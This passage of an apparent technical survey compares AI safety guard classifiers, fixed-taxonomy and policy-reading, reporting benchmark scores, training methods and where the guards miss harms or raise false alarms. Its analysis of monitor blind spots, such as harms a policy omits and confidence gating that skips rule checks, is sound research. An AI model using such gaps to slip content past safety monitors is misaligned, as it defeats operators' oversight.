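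Missing categories can explain only part of this. About 335 of the violations are in categories with no obvious counterpart in Llama Guard 3's MLCommons taxonomy, such as profanity, political figures and spam. The other 557 or so are in categories with clearer counterparts, including terrorism, hate speech and illegal goods. A guard that flagged all of these 557 and nothing else would have an F1 of about 77%. Llama Guard 3 must therefore have missed almost all the violations in these categories too.

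Roblox may apply a stricter standard in those categories, or its examples may be unusually subtle. It is also unclear whether each competing guard received Roblox's definitions in a usable form. Scores for each category and labels for the same responses under the MLCommons policy would help distinguish these explanations.

Roblox Guard's own score doesn't show how it handles an unfamiliar taxonomy. Nandwana and colleagues gave Roblox's policy to an LLM and asked it for prompts that might get around the rules. Other LLMs wrote the responses and labelled them. These synthetic examples make up about 45% of the guard's 384,233 training examples.

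The team also trained versions without some of the ingredients.

| Version of Roblox Guard | RobloxGuard-Eval | OpenAI moderation data | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 79.6% | 70.3% | 86.4% |
| No synthetic examples | 20.3% | 49.2% | 77.1% |
| No written reasoning in training | 82.3% | 67.0% | 87.6% |
| Fixed order of reasoning, label and category | 80.7% | 71.3% | 83.4% |

The version without synthetic examples was trained only on AEGIS, WildGuard and BeaverTails, so its 20.3% is a better estimate of how such training transfers to Roblox's rules. The figure is still uncertain. This version gave no valid answers on HarmBench, so some of its failures elsewhere could be formatting errors. It also had far less training data, and no control version was trained with the same number of examples removed at random.

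Nandwana and colleagues added written reasoning and varied the order of the answer to help the guard adapt to new policies. Removing either slightly improved the guard's score on RobloxGuard-Eval, although both helped on some other benchmarks. The full version had the lowest F1 of the seven guards tested on OpenAI's moderation data, whose taxonomy was not part of its training, and the highest on ToxicChat, which was also new to it.

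### Comparisons of current guards

The 2026 comparisons include newer guards and cover false alarms in more depth. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) ran several guards on samples from eight datasets with different labelling rules. One of the guards, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, reads a policy as part of its input. Each cell below gives accuracy, then F1.

| Guard | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | XSTest |
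|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.32 | 0.98 / 0.93 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.50 / 0.64 | 0.69 / 0.49 | 0.94 / 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.30 | 0.82 / 0.61 |

No guard did well on all three benchmarks. The policy-reading guard made very few mistakes on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but it did poorly on ToxicChat. Judging from its XSTest figures, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 15% to 21% of the harmless items. Each sample has only 180 to 270 items, so small differences between guards mean little.

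Scores for the same guard also vary widely between papers. On WildGuard's test data, Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 0.482 for ShieldGemma-9B, while Suleymanov and colleagues report 0.11. Nandwana and colleagues report 88.1% for a version they call ShieldGemma-7B, a size that Google's paper does not list. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain this range. ShieldGemma gives a probability for each written principle, so the choice of principles and threshold could matter more. A low score in a cross-taxonomy test may partly reflect how the researchers set up the guard.

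Converting labels from one taxonomy to another can also favour a particular guard. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish classifier of the same name, compares it with HerBERT-PL-Guard on a dataset with labels converted by software to Llama Guard's categories, which HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained on. HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 of 0.816 and flagged 7.0% of harmless texts, while Baszta had an F1 of 0.562 and flagged 35.7%. On a cyberbullying dataset, Baszta scored higher, with 0.669 against 0.459. The paper attributes Baszta's worse result on the first dataset partly to the labels, but accepts that they don't excuse its high rate of false alarms.

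*Bielik Guard* (2026), about another Polish classifier, argues that researchers shouldn't exaggerate the problem of mismatched taxonomies. It judges each guard by that guard's own policy, and reports that even by that standard, multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of Polish prompts. This is a reasonable way to measure false alarms, but it can't show which harms a guard misses because its policy omits them.

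Benchmark labels can be wrong under any policy. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined some of its guard's mistakes on five benchmarks and found that many false alarms involved content that arguably should have been flagged. It concludes that the guard's true false-alarm rate is lower than the benchmarks suggest. But it examined only cases where the guard and the label disagreed, which misses any case where a guard agrees with a wrong label, as RSafe did about Superman's address.

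Agreement between AI judges doesn't establish where a category's threshold should be either. In *ToVo*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) had LLMs vote on whether texts violated categories from several moderation tools. On sexual content, the votes matched OpenAI's tool 91% of the time but Llama Guard 2 only 76% of the time. When their own trained models disagreed with a tool, Luong and colleagues suggested that the two might have different thresholds for harmful content under the same category name.

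Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets under one taxonomy of 15 categories. Three LLMs labelled every item, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the LLMs didn't fully agree. (The LLMs had to choose exactly the same categories, so many of these disputes may not have been about whether an item was safe.)

Without further training, guards were much better at detecting harm than at classifying it under the new taxonomy. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 70% for labeling content as safe or unsafe, but 14% for assigning categories, pooled over all labels. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored 80% and 38%. Some of this gap may come from mismatched category names, which would matter less to an operator who only wants to block harmful content.

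Mo and colleagues then fine-tuned the guards on seven of the datasets and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data. All the labels followed the same taxonomy, so differences in policy couldn't have caused a change in performance.

| Fine-tuned guard | F1 on familiar datasets | F1 on held-out datasets | Accuracy on held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5% | 66.1% | 84.8% |
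| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9% | 65.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3% | 36.9% | 81.5% |

F1 may have fallen partly because unsafe items are rarer in the held-out data, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy and F1 imply that it caught at most about 35% of the unsafe items. Fomin's probe also lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, though without a shared taxonomy.

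## Guard models that read a written policy

An operator can extend a policy-reading guard to a new harm by adding a rule to its prompt instead of collecting examples and retraining. This works only if the guard bases its judgment on the rule. RSafe caught more harmful prompts when it was given a benchmark's own categories, but its training had already covered many of those harms. Developers have trained more recent guards on far more varied rules, many of them unrelated to safety.

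### Training on made-up policies

Air Canada's chatbot once offered a refund by mistake, and a tribunal held the airline to it. No standard harm taxonomy lists unauthorised refunds. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, use this case to argue that guards should accept any rule an operator writes. They built a dataset, DynaBench, to train guards to do this:

1. People wrote about 500 rules, and LLMs helped expand them to 5,000. One rule forbids discounts, and another allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days. Reviewers removed unclear rules.
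2. Software combined the rules into 40,000 policies, most of them only a few rules long. An LLM reworded the rules so that the same one appeared in different forms.
3. For each policy, an LLM wrote a conversation between a user and a company's chatbot. In some conversations the user tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule.
4. GPT-4o checked the conversation against one rule at a time. If the chatbot broke any rule, the conversation counted as a violation.

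Checking one rule at a time is easier than checking a whole policy, so GPT-4o could label examples fairly reliably, though it might have failed if given all the rules at once. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels on 743 of the more difficult examples.

The training loss for each example is

−ln P(y | r, x)

where r is the set of rules, x the conversation and y the correct verdict. A fixed-taxonomy guard learns P(y | x) instead, without r. Suppose a chatbot offers a 10% discount in two identical conversations. One policy forbids discounts, and the other covers only returns. A guard that ignores the rules can do no better than give each verdict a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A guard that uses the rules can bring the loss close to zero.

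The team built its guard, also called DynaGuard, from Qwen3, a series of general LLMs from Alibaba. They first trained it on 40,000 DynaBench examples and 40,000 from existing safety datasets, whose labels they turned into short policies, such as a rule against enabling hate speech. About a third of the examples included written reasoning before the verdict. The team then trained the guard with reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples.

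### DynaGuard on rules kept out of training

The DynaBench test set has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training set. People planned each conversation and LLMs helped write it. The policies are longer than those in training, with a median of 10 rules and a maximum of 91. Some rules require the guard to count events or combine facts from several turns.

| Model | F1 on DynaBench | Average F1 on six safety benchmarks |
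|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B, no written reasoning | 72.5% | 79.6% |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 65.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0% | 81.5% |
| WildGuard | 20.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning about a fixed set of harms, had the best average score on the safety benchmarks but one of the worst scores on DynaBench. Being good at detecting conventional harms evidently doesn't make a model good at applying new rules.

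The low scores may exaggerate the difference. Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the whole policy as one custom category named "Policy Violations", which is unlike anything in its training. GuardReasoner's F1 rose from 22.0% to 51.1% when it answered without its usual reasoning, so the format of the task mattered. General models also did well. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 LLM with no special training as a guard, came within 3 points of DynaGuard-8B.

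The test rules are new to DynaGuard but similar to its training rules, since the same team produced both sets and both concern company chatbots. Hoover and colleagues ran a more demanding test with Qwen3-4B, checking whether training on business rules helps a model judge conventional harms.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets only | 79.6% | 33.3% |
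| DynaBench only | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Both, with twice as many examples | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Training on DynaBench's data, which contains no safety taxonomy, raised the score on WildGuard by 27 points, while training on safety data raised the score on DynaBench by less than 7 points. Training on many different rules therefore seems to transfer to unfamiliar rules much better than training on a fixed list of harms.

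This is good evidence, with some limits. Qwen3-4B had already learned a lot about violence and hate speech from its general training, so these harms were missing only from its guard training. Before that training, the model may also have lost points for answering in the wrong format, which any guard training would fix. Some DynaBench rules, such as one against references to warfare, are also close to safety topics.

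Written reasoning may have helped with the transfer. A version trained only on DynaBench labels had an F1 of 53.2% on WildGuard, compared with 68.0% for the version that also had reasoning examples and reinforcement learning. On DynaBench itself the two were almost equal, at 75.9% and 75.4%. The experiment added reasoning and reinforcement learning together, so it can't separate their effects.

Hoover and colleagues also used instructions from IFEval, a test of how well LLMs follow instructions, as policies. When Ministral-8B broke an instruction, DynaGuard explained the violation and Ministral-8B tried again. This raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other guard models did not improve it.

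### Relabelling the same content under different rules

A guard can learn to ignore the policy in its prompt. If every training example about weapons is unsafe, the guard can classify them all correctly by recognising weapons. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this shortcut in *SingGuard*. Their guard, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, covers text and images.

Guard models that read a written policy judge the same content under several policies and work out the label again for each one. For example, if a locksmith's post explained how to open a jammed front door without a key, the model would label the post separately under each policy.

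| Change to the policy | Relevant rule in the prompt | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | No instructions for opening locks without a key | Unsafe |
| Exemption added | The same, except for advice from locksmiths | Safe |
| Rule removed | None | Safe |
| New rule in place of the old one | No home-repair advice | Unsafe |

After the policy is edited, the guard model has to check what the current rules say about a post on locks, because recognising the topic is no longer enough. Other edits widen or narrow a rule, change how much evidence it requires, or give one rule priority over another.

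The training data also varies how it presents the rules. A policy may appear in full, as a summary, or as a list of titles. Some policies include only a few categories, merge several rules into one, or rename categories. This discourages the guard from relying on a familiar title or a rule's usual place in the list.

One LLM proposes a rule outside the original taxonomy, along with a verdict on a piece of content. Other models check that the rule is general, applies to the content and doesn't repeat an existing rule. An example of such a rule is a ban on certain behaviour in a sports setting.

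SingGuard can give a quick verdict or write out its reasoning, marking each active rule as hit, not hit or not applicable. Reinforcement learning then gives 0.8 of the reward for the correct verdict and 0.2 for naming the correct rule. An answer that flags the right content under the wrong rule still earns 0.8, so the reward for using the current policy is fairly weak. The model therefore has to learn to use the policy mostly from the relabelled examples.

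The test has 2,000 examples, 500 for each of four situations. Each prompt also contains rules that don't apply. The table below shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with "harmful" and "harmless" defined by the guard's default taxonomy.

| Content | Rule that applies | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, quick | SingGuard, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | New rule only | Unsafe | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
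| Harmless | New rule only | Unsafe | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| Harmful | None | Safe | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Harmless | None | Safe | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |

With reasoning, SingGuard averaged 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without guard training. Combining the rows in pairs shows that the gain came from catching more prohibited content. SingGuard caught 66.4% of the content that a new rule prohibited, while Qwen caught 45.2%. SingGuard also wrongly flagged slightly more permitted content, 18.1% compared with 15.9%.

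The guard still hadn't let go of its default taxonomy. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmful content that no current rule prohibited, but only 8.4% of harmless content. Qwen had a gap of about the same size, with 26.2% and 5.6%. Relabelling made SingGuard much better at enforcing new rules but no better at dropping old ones. (Harmful content may also be harder to clear for another reason, if the remaining rules resemble the deleted one.)

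SingGuard also enforced new rules better on content that it already classified as harmful. It caught 75.8% of that content but only 57.0% of harmless content that a new rule prohibited. So a rule against an unusual harm probably needs more testing than one against a variation on a familiar harm.

### OpenAI's multi-policy accuracy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that read a written policy and have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the internal tool they are based on, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy questions. The announcement suggests uses well outside conventional safety, such as finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum or fake reviews on a shopping site.

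OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measures the two models by multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once and labels a text under each. The text counts as correct only if every label is right. Suppose the policies cover hate speech, self-harm and fraud, and a text violates only the fraud policy. A model that flags it for both self-harm and fraud gets two of the three labels right but scores zero for that text.

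| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These figures look low partly because the measure is strict. If errors were independent and each text came with five policies, an accuracy of 46.3% would mean about 86% of individual labels were right. With ten policies, it would be about 93%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

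OpenAI started from the gpt-oss models, which are general LLMs. Training them to apply policies raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller one's by 11.5. The smaller safeguard model also scored 0.4 points higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, but that difference is small and OpenAI reports no margin of error.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the guards' training included these policies. The results therefore show how well the guards apply several policies at once, which may differ from how well they apply a new one.

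The wording of the policy may matter a great deal. OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.9% on ToxicChat for the smaller safeguard model, using a short prompt adapted from some of its internal policies. Suleymanov and colleagues measured 32% for the same model on a sample of ToxicChat. The samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that the guard's instructions differed too. An operator who writes a poor policy could get results much closer to 32%.

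### Keeping the image and changing the policy

A direct way to test whether a guard uses its policy is to change the policy and keep the content the same. Two studies do this with images, but their results may not carry over to text, since a guard that misjudges an image may have failed to recognize something in it.

The first is PolicyShiftBench, built from 265 images and introduced in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows alcohol, a tattoo or a recognisable face. Software then applied each policy to the majority answers. For example, a policy for street-view maps blocks recognisable faces and licence plates, while one for social media allows both. Because the labels follow from fixed formulas, an image's label changes only when the policy does.

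The benchmark has 28 policies in seven categories, and each prompt includes one from each category. It pairs the images with different sets of policies to make 2,000 test items. Half should be blocked and half allowed, and all but three of the images appear in both halves.

Song and colleagues measure sensitivity to the policy with the Policy Shift Score (PSS). They group the test items by image and category, then find every pair within a group that has different correct verdicts. A pair counts as a success only if the guard gets both items right. The score for a group is

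s = successful pairs / all pairs with different correct verdicts

and the PSS is the average of s over all groups.

Suppose the image is a plate of beef and only the policy on cultural and religious sensitivity changes. The table uses three of the benchmark's policies and two invented guards.

| Policy | What it blocks | Correct verdict | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halal and kosher | Pork, alcohol | Allow | Block | Block |
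| Formal Japanese etiquette | Tattoos, offensive gestures, breaches of etiquette | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Hindu context | Beef, offensive gestures, cultural taboos | Block | Block | Block |

The correct verdicts differ within two pairs of policies: the Hindu policy with the halal and kosher one, and the Hindu policy with the Japanese one. Guard A blocks everything and gets neither pair right, so its score is 0. Guard B gets only the second pair right, so its score is 0.5. If Guard B scored 1 on the only other group in the test, its PSS would be 0.75, or 75%.

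| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking everything (calculated) | 50.0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 53.4% | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6% | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% |

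Song and colleagues cite guards such as GuardReasoner-VL-3B, with an F1 of 59.2% and a PSS of 3.2%, as evidence that a guard can recognise risky images without revising its verdict when the policy changes. The F1 alone doesn't show that the guard recognises risky images, since blocking every image would score higher. Accuracy is more informative, because a guard that judged only the image would get about half the items right, which is roughly the accuracy of the three specialised guards in the table.

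UnsafeBench, where each image has a single label, provides better evidence that such guards can detect harm. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B had an F1 of 62.4% there, the second-highest of the nine models that Song and colleagues compared, despite its PSS of 4.0%. The UnsafeBench results for GuardReasoner-VL are less clear. Bai and colleagues list an F1 of 84.2%, but Song and colleagues report 38.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

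### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard, the guard that Song and colleagues trained, learned partly from matched pairs. Each pair shows the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that allows it. One term of the loss is

max(0, m − (s₊ − s₋))

where s₊ is the guard's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, s₋ is its score under the other policy, and m is the required gap. If m is 2 and the scores are 1.5 and 1.0, the loss is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The loss reaches zero once the gap is at least 2. A guard that gives the image the same score under both policies always has a loss of m, however good it is at recognising harm.

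This resembles SingGuard's relabelling, but here the loss includes a term that directly compares the two verdicts. Without that term, the 7-billion-parameter guard's average F1 was 59.2% instead of 76.9%, even though it trained on the same pairs. Training on examples with changed labels may therefore not be enough unless the loss also compares the verdicts.

Twelve of the 28 policies were absent from training. PolicyShiftGuard-7B had an accuracy of 86.3% on the familiar policies and 69.9% on the unfamiliar ones. People scored 88% and 90%, so the unfamiliar policies were no harder for humans. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview did better than PolicyShiftGuard on the unfamiliar policies by accuracy, with 78.3%, but worse by PSS, with 55.9% against 70.4%. (The two measures weight the items differently, because the PSS counts each group of items equally.)

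A written policy can differ sharply from ordinary ideas of safety. One unfamiliar policy, from an identity-verification service, blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card. Most privacy rules do the opposite, so a guard that relied on what usually counts as a privacy violation would apply this policy backwards.

### Five policies for one set of images

The second image study, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), changes both the image and the policy. The researchers took harmful images from an existing test set and used an image editor to make a harmless copy of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 of these pairs under five policies. The most permissive policy allows all the images, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss.

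Piao and colleagues argue that guards trained under a single policy overfit to it. They report that such guards fail on other policies and lose some of their general ability to follow instructions. Song and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of F1 scores over classes, on the same benchmark, and their results are consistent with this claim.

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 61.7% |
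| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no guard training | 48.7% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 45.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 38.3% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 32.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 27.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat every guard model except PolicyShiftGuard. Training a model to detect harm may therefore make it worse at applying an unusual policy.

The training method also matters. QwenGuard and SafeGuard-VL-RL, the guard that Piao and colleagues made, learned from the same data. QwenGuard learned to reproduce the correct answers, while SafeGuard-VL-RL used reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers about an image and a policy and received a reward when the verdict was right. SafeGuard-VL-RL scored 12.8 points higher than QwenGuard but slightly lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The benchmark has about 120 images, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

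### Accuracy, cost and effort compared

Policy-reading guards and fixed-taxonomy guards are about equally accurate on conventional harms. GuardReasoner-8B and DynaGuard-8B scored within half a point of each other on the six safety benchmarks that Hoover and colleagues used. When the rules are unfamiliar, policy-reading guards are much more accurate, even allowing for the awkward format that some of the fixed-taxonomy guards had to use.

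Adding a category takes less work with a guard that reads a written policy than with an ordinary classifier. OpenAI explains that an ordinary classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and retraining. Roblox's developers, for instance, had to generate a large synthetic dataset before their guard could apply the platform's own rules well.

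Bai and colleagues warn that vague or conflicting rules can produce inconsistent verdicts. Each added rule may also make the others harder to apply. Hoover and colleagues found that the general Qwen3 model became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. An operator who adds a rule would need to retest the old ones too.

Policy-reading guards can also use more computing power, since many of them write out their reasoning before each verdict. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. To reduce this use in areas such as biology and self-harm, it runs small classifiers to find relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content.

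This arrangement brings back some of the problems of a fixed taxonomy. If no small classifier covers a new harm, the content may never reach the model that reads the policy, so a new rule in the prompt would have no effect on it. An operator who adds a rule has to check that the first stage passes the relevant content to that model. Checking a random sample of the content it doesn't pass on would also show what the classifiers miss.

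### The case for training on one policy

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-reading guard. For complex risks, OpenAI suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort.

The main obstacle is the cost of the examples. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, try to remove it by generating all of the training data from a description of the task and a few unlabelled samples. Both work at Plurai, an AI company. Their method has four steps:

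1. An LLM lists ways in which cases could differ, such as wording that reverses the meaning of a question.
2. It picks one of these and a label, then writes a borderline case that should have that label.
3. Another LLM argues for the label in front of a panel of LLM judges. The case enters the training data only if all the judges agree.
4. If they don't agree, the first LLM uses their objections to rewrite the case. It drops the case after too many failed attempts.

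One rule tells a chatbot to respond differently when a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times. The LLM wrote a conversation in which a user asks whether adding selections to a bet increases the payout, then whether it decreases the payout, then whether removing some would lower it. These were meant to count as different questions, but one judge considered them the same question rephrased. The LLM then removed one of them, which made the label clear because two questions are too few to trigger the rule.

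Mazza and Levi trained small models on such data and tested them on four tasks, two of which used rules from the DynaBench test set. The table gives accuracy on the test cases that people selected or wrote.

| Task | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | GPT-5-mini | Qwen 3B, trained on the task | GPT-4.1-nano, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 89% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Employees' locations | 77% | 87% | 80% | 87% |
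| Research plans | 87% | 92% | 87% | 93% |
| Health compliance | 75% | 73% | 79% | 89% |

The trained GPT-4.1-nano beat the policy-reading guard by 6 to 14 points on every task. Before this training, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on the first task was only 52%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat a guard almost seven times its size, but its leads of 3 or 4 points are only three to eight test cases.

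The results support training on one policy when that policy is narrow and stable, but they are weaker evidence against policy-reading guards in general. GPT-5-mini, which received only the task description, nearly matched the trained GPT-4.1-nano on three of the four tasks. The comparison also leaves out DynaGuard, even though half of the tasks come from its benchmark. Each trained model handles a single task, so an operator with 40 rules might need dozens of models.

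BARRED also blurs the distinction between the two kinds of guard. Its training data comes from a written policy, so adding a category starts with writing a rule in both cases. The two kinds differ in when a model interprets that rule. With BARRED, LLMs interpret the policy while generating the data, and the finished classifier applies what it learned. If the judges all misread a rule in the same way, the classifier learns their mistake, and correcting the rule later requires generating new data and retraining.

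### Policy-reading guards that answer quickly

Mazza and Levi also argue that policy-reading guards need to be large and slow. Several recent guards suggest otherwise, because they can answer without writing out their reasoning. DynaGuard-8B lost only 0.6 points on DynaBench when it skipped the reasoning, and the 1.7-billion-parameter DynaGuard still beat a Qwen3-8B that had not been trained as a guard.

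SingGuard has a mode that reasons only when confidence in its first verdict is low. The confidence is that verdict's share of the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe", a calculation similar to ShieldGemma's. If the confidence is below a set threshold, the guard checks the rules one by one. For example, a confidence of 0.75 triggers this check when the threshold is 0.9 but not when it is 0.7.

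| SingGuard mode | Accuracy when rules change | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict | 72.0% | 0.43 seconds |
| Reasoning when unsure | 73.8% | 0.67 seconds |
| Reasoning every time | 74.2% | 7.28 seconds |

The mixed mode keeps most of the benefit of reasoning in less than a tenth of the time. But it depends on the guard's confidence being reliable, and Bai and colleagues note that it may not be on unfamiliar kinds of content. A guard that confidently applied an old rule would never reach the step where it checks the new ones.

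Reasoning doesn't always help. Song and colleagues trained versions of PolicyShiftGuard with and without it, and average F1 was 12.3 points higher for the 7-billion-parameter version without reasoning. That version was also faster than two guards built around fixed categories, taking 0.16 seconds per image compared with 0.28 seconds for Llama Guard 4 and 3.3 seconds for GuardReasoner-VL-7B.

These results address the objection about speed better than the one about accuracy. To settle the question of accuracy, researchers could train two copies of one base model, one on a single policy and the other on many policies that exclude it, and test both on the same cases. Repeating this for several policies would show how much accuracy an operator gives up to be able to change the rules.

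### Harms that nobody has written down

Both approaches need someone to notice a harm and describe it. BARRED can't generate examples for a policy that doesn't exist, and a policy-reading guard has no instruction to flag a harm that its policy omits. In SingGuard's test, the correct verdict for a harmful item that matches none of the current rules is "safe". PolicyShiftBench works the same way. One of its policies covers hate speech, profanity and sexual advertising in images but not fraud, so an image that promises a free prize in return for a money transfer should pass if the other active policies allow it.

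Training a guard to follow its policy closely can thus remove some accidental protection. A guard that still applies its old categories may flag dangerous content that the current policy omits by mistake. Benchmarks count this as an error, and it often is one, for example when a medical service deliberately allows images that other platforms block. But the guard cannot distinguish deliberate permission from an oversight unless the policy makes the difference clear.

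Operators can reduce the risk by starting with broad rules. When OpenAI launches a model, it often begins with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. But even a strict policy covers only the subjects its writers thought of. They could add a final rule against any other serious harm, but the guard would then have to judge for itself what counts as serious harm.

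## Recognising a harm that fits no listed category

When content involves an unlisted harm, a guard model with a catch-all rule against "any other serious harm" has to flag the content as unsafe, recognise that no listed category fits, and name the new harm. The flag is enough for an operator who only wants to block content, but whoever maintains the taxonomy also needs the other two, because a harm filed under the wrong category looks like one the taxonomy already covers.

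Suppose a guard model's list contains hate speech, fraud and violence against people, and a user asks how to train a dog for dogfights. The guard labels the request "unsafe, violence against people". The unsafe flag is correct, but the category doesn't fit, and the guard doesn't propose a new one such as "animal cruelty". A test that checks only the flag would count this output as correct.

### How ProGuard learns to name a missing category

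In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard for all three tasks. It judges text and images and comes in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its taxonomy has 11 categories, divided into 28 narrower ones, and its training set has about 87,000 examples.

The researchers randomly remove some categories from the list in the prompt. If the content is unsafe and its category is still on the list, the guard should give that category's code. If the category is missing, the guard should still answer "unsafe" and propose a name for the category in about four words.

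Many different names could be right, so the researchers wrote a bank of five synonyms for each category. For animal abuse, the bank includes "Cruelty to Animals" and "Inhumane Treatment of Animals". In simplified form, the reward for an unsafe item whose category is missing is

r = 0 if the guard picks a listed category

r = s(n, B) if the guard proposes a new name n

where B is the synonym bank and s measures how close n is in meaning to the names in B. If the guard calls the dogfighting request "harming animals for sport" and the similarity is 0.8, it earns 0.8. If it picks "violence against people", it earns nothing. The full formula has separate settings for the highest similarity and the average.

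The reinforcement learning works as it did for RSafe, but with 16 answers per example instead of four. To check the reward, the researchers showed people pairs of proposed names whose scores differed by more than 0.1. People preferred the higher-scoring name more than 80% of the time in every category. The reward can therefore separate clearly better names from worse ones, but the check left out pairs with closer scores.

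### Flagging compared with categorising

Even with a complete list, choosing the right category is much harder than flagging a prompt as unsafe. The table gives the average F1 for classifying text prompts as safe or unsafe, then the accuracy of the chosen category on two outside datasets.

| Model | Safe or unsafe (F1) | Category, AEGIS2.0 | Category, OpenAI moderation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 90% | 49% | 77% |
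| Llama Guard 4 | 85% | 25% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 58% | 85% |

The F1 scores are hard to compare with those from other studies. Llama Guard 3 gets 92% on ToxicChat here, while Suleymanov and colleagues measured 30% on a sample of the same dataset. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues averaged F1 over safe and unsafe items. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which presents a later guard for text and images, calculates F1 for the unsafe class only. It reports that ProGuard-3B averages 75.0% over 11 outside tests for flagging alone.

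### The test with half the categories removed

To test ProGuard on missing categories, the researchers randomly removed half of the categories from each of seven benchmarks. The models had to decide whether each unsafe item belonged to a category still on the list. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard-3B | ProGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
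| AEGIS2.0 | 31.8% | 35.7% | 55.4% | 63.6% |
| OpenAI moderation data | 27.5% | 33.9% | 39.2% | 67.9% |
| BeaverTails-V | 43.2% | 51.1% | 45.9% | 63.1% |
| LlavaGuard | 19.4% | 57.1% | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| ProGuard, text | 17.1% | 31.7% | 48.3% | 56.9% |
| ProGuard, text and image | 30.4% | 43.0% | 50.2% | 60.3% |
| ProGuard, image | 15.0% | 48.4% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
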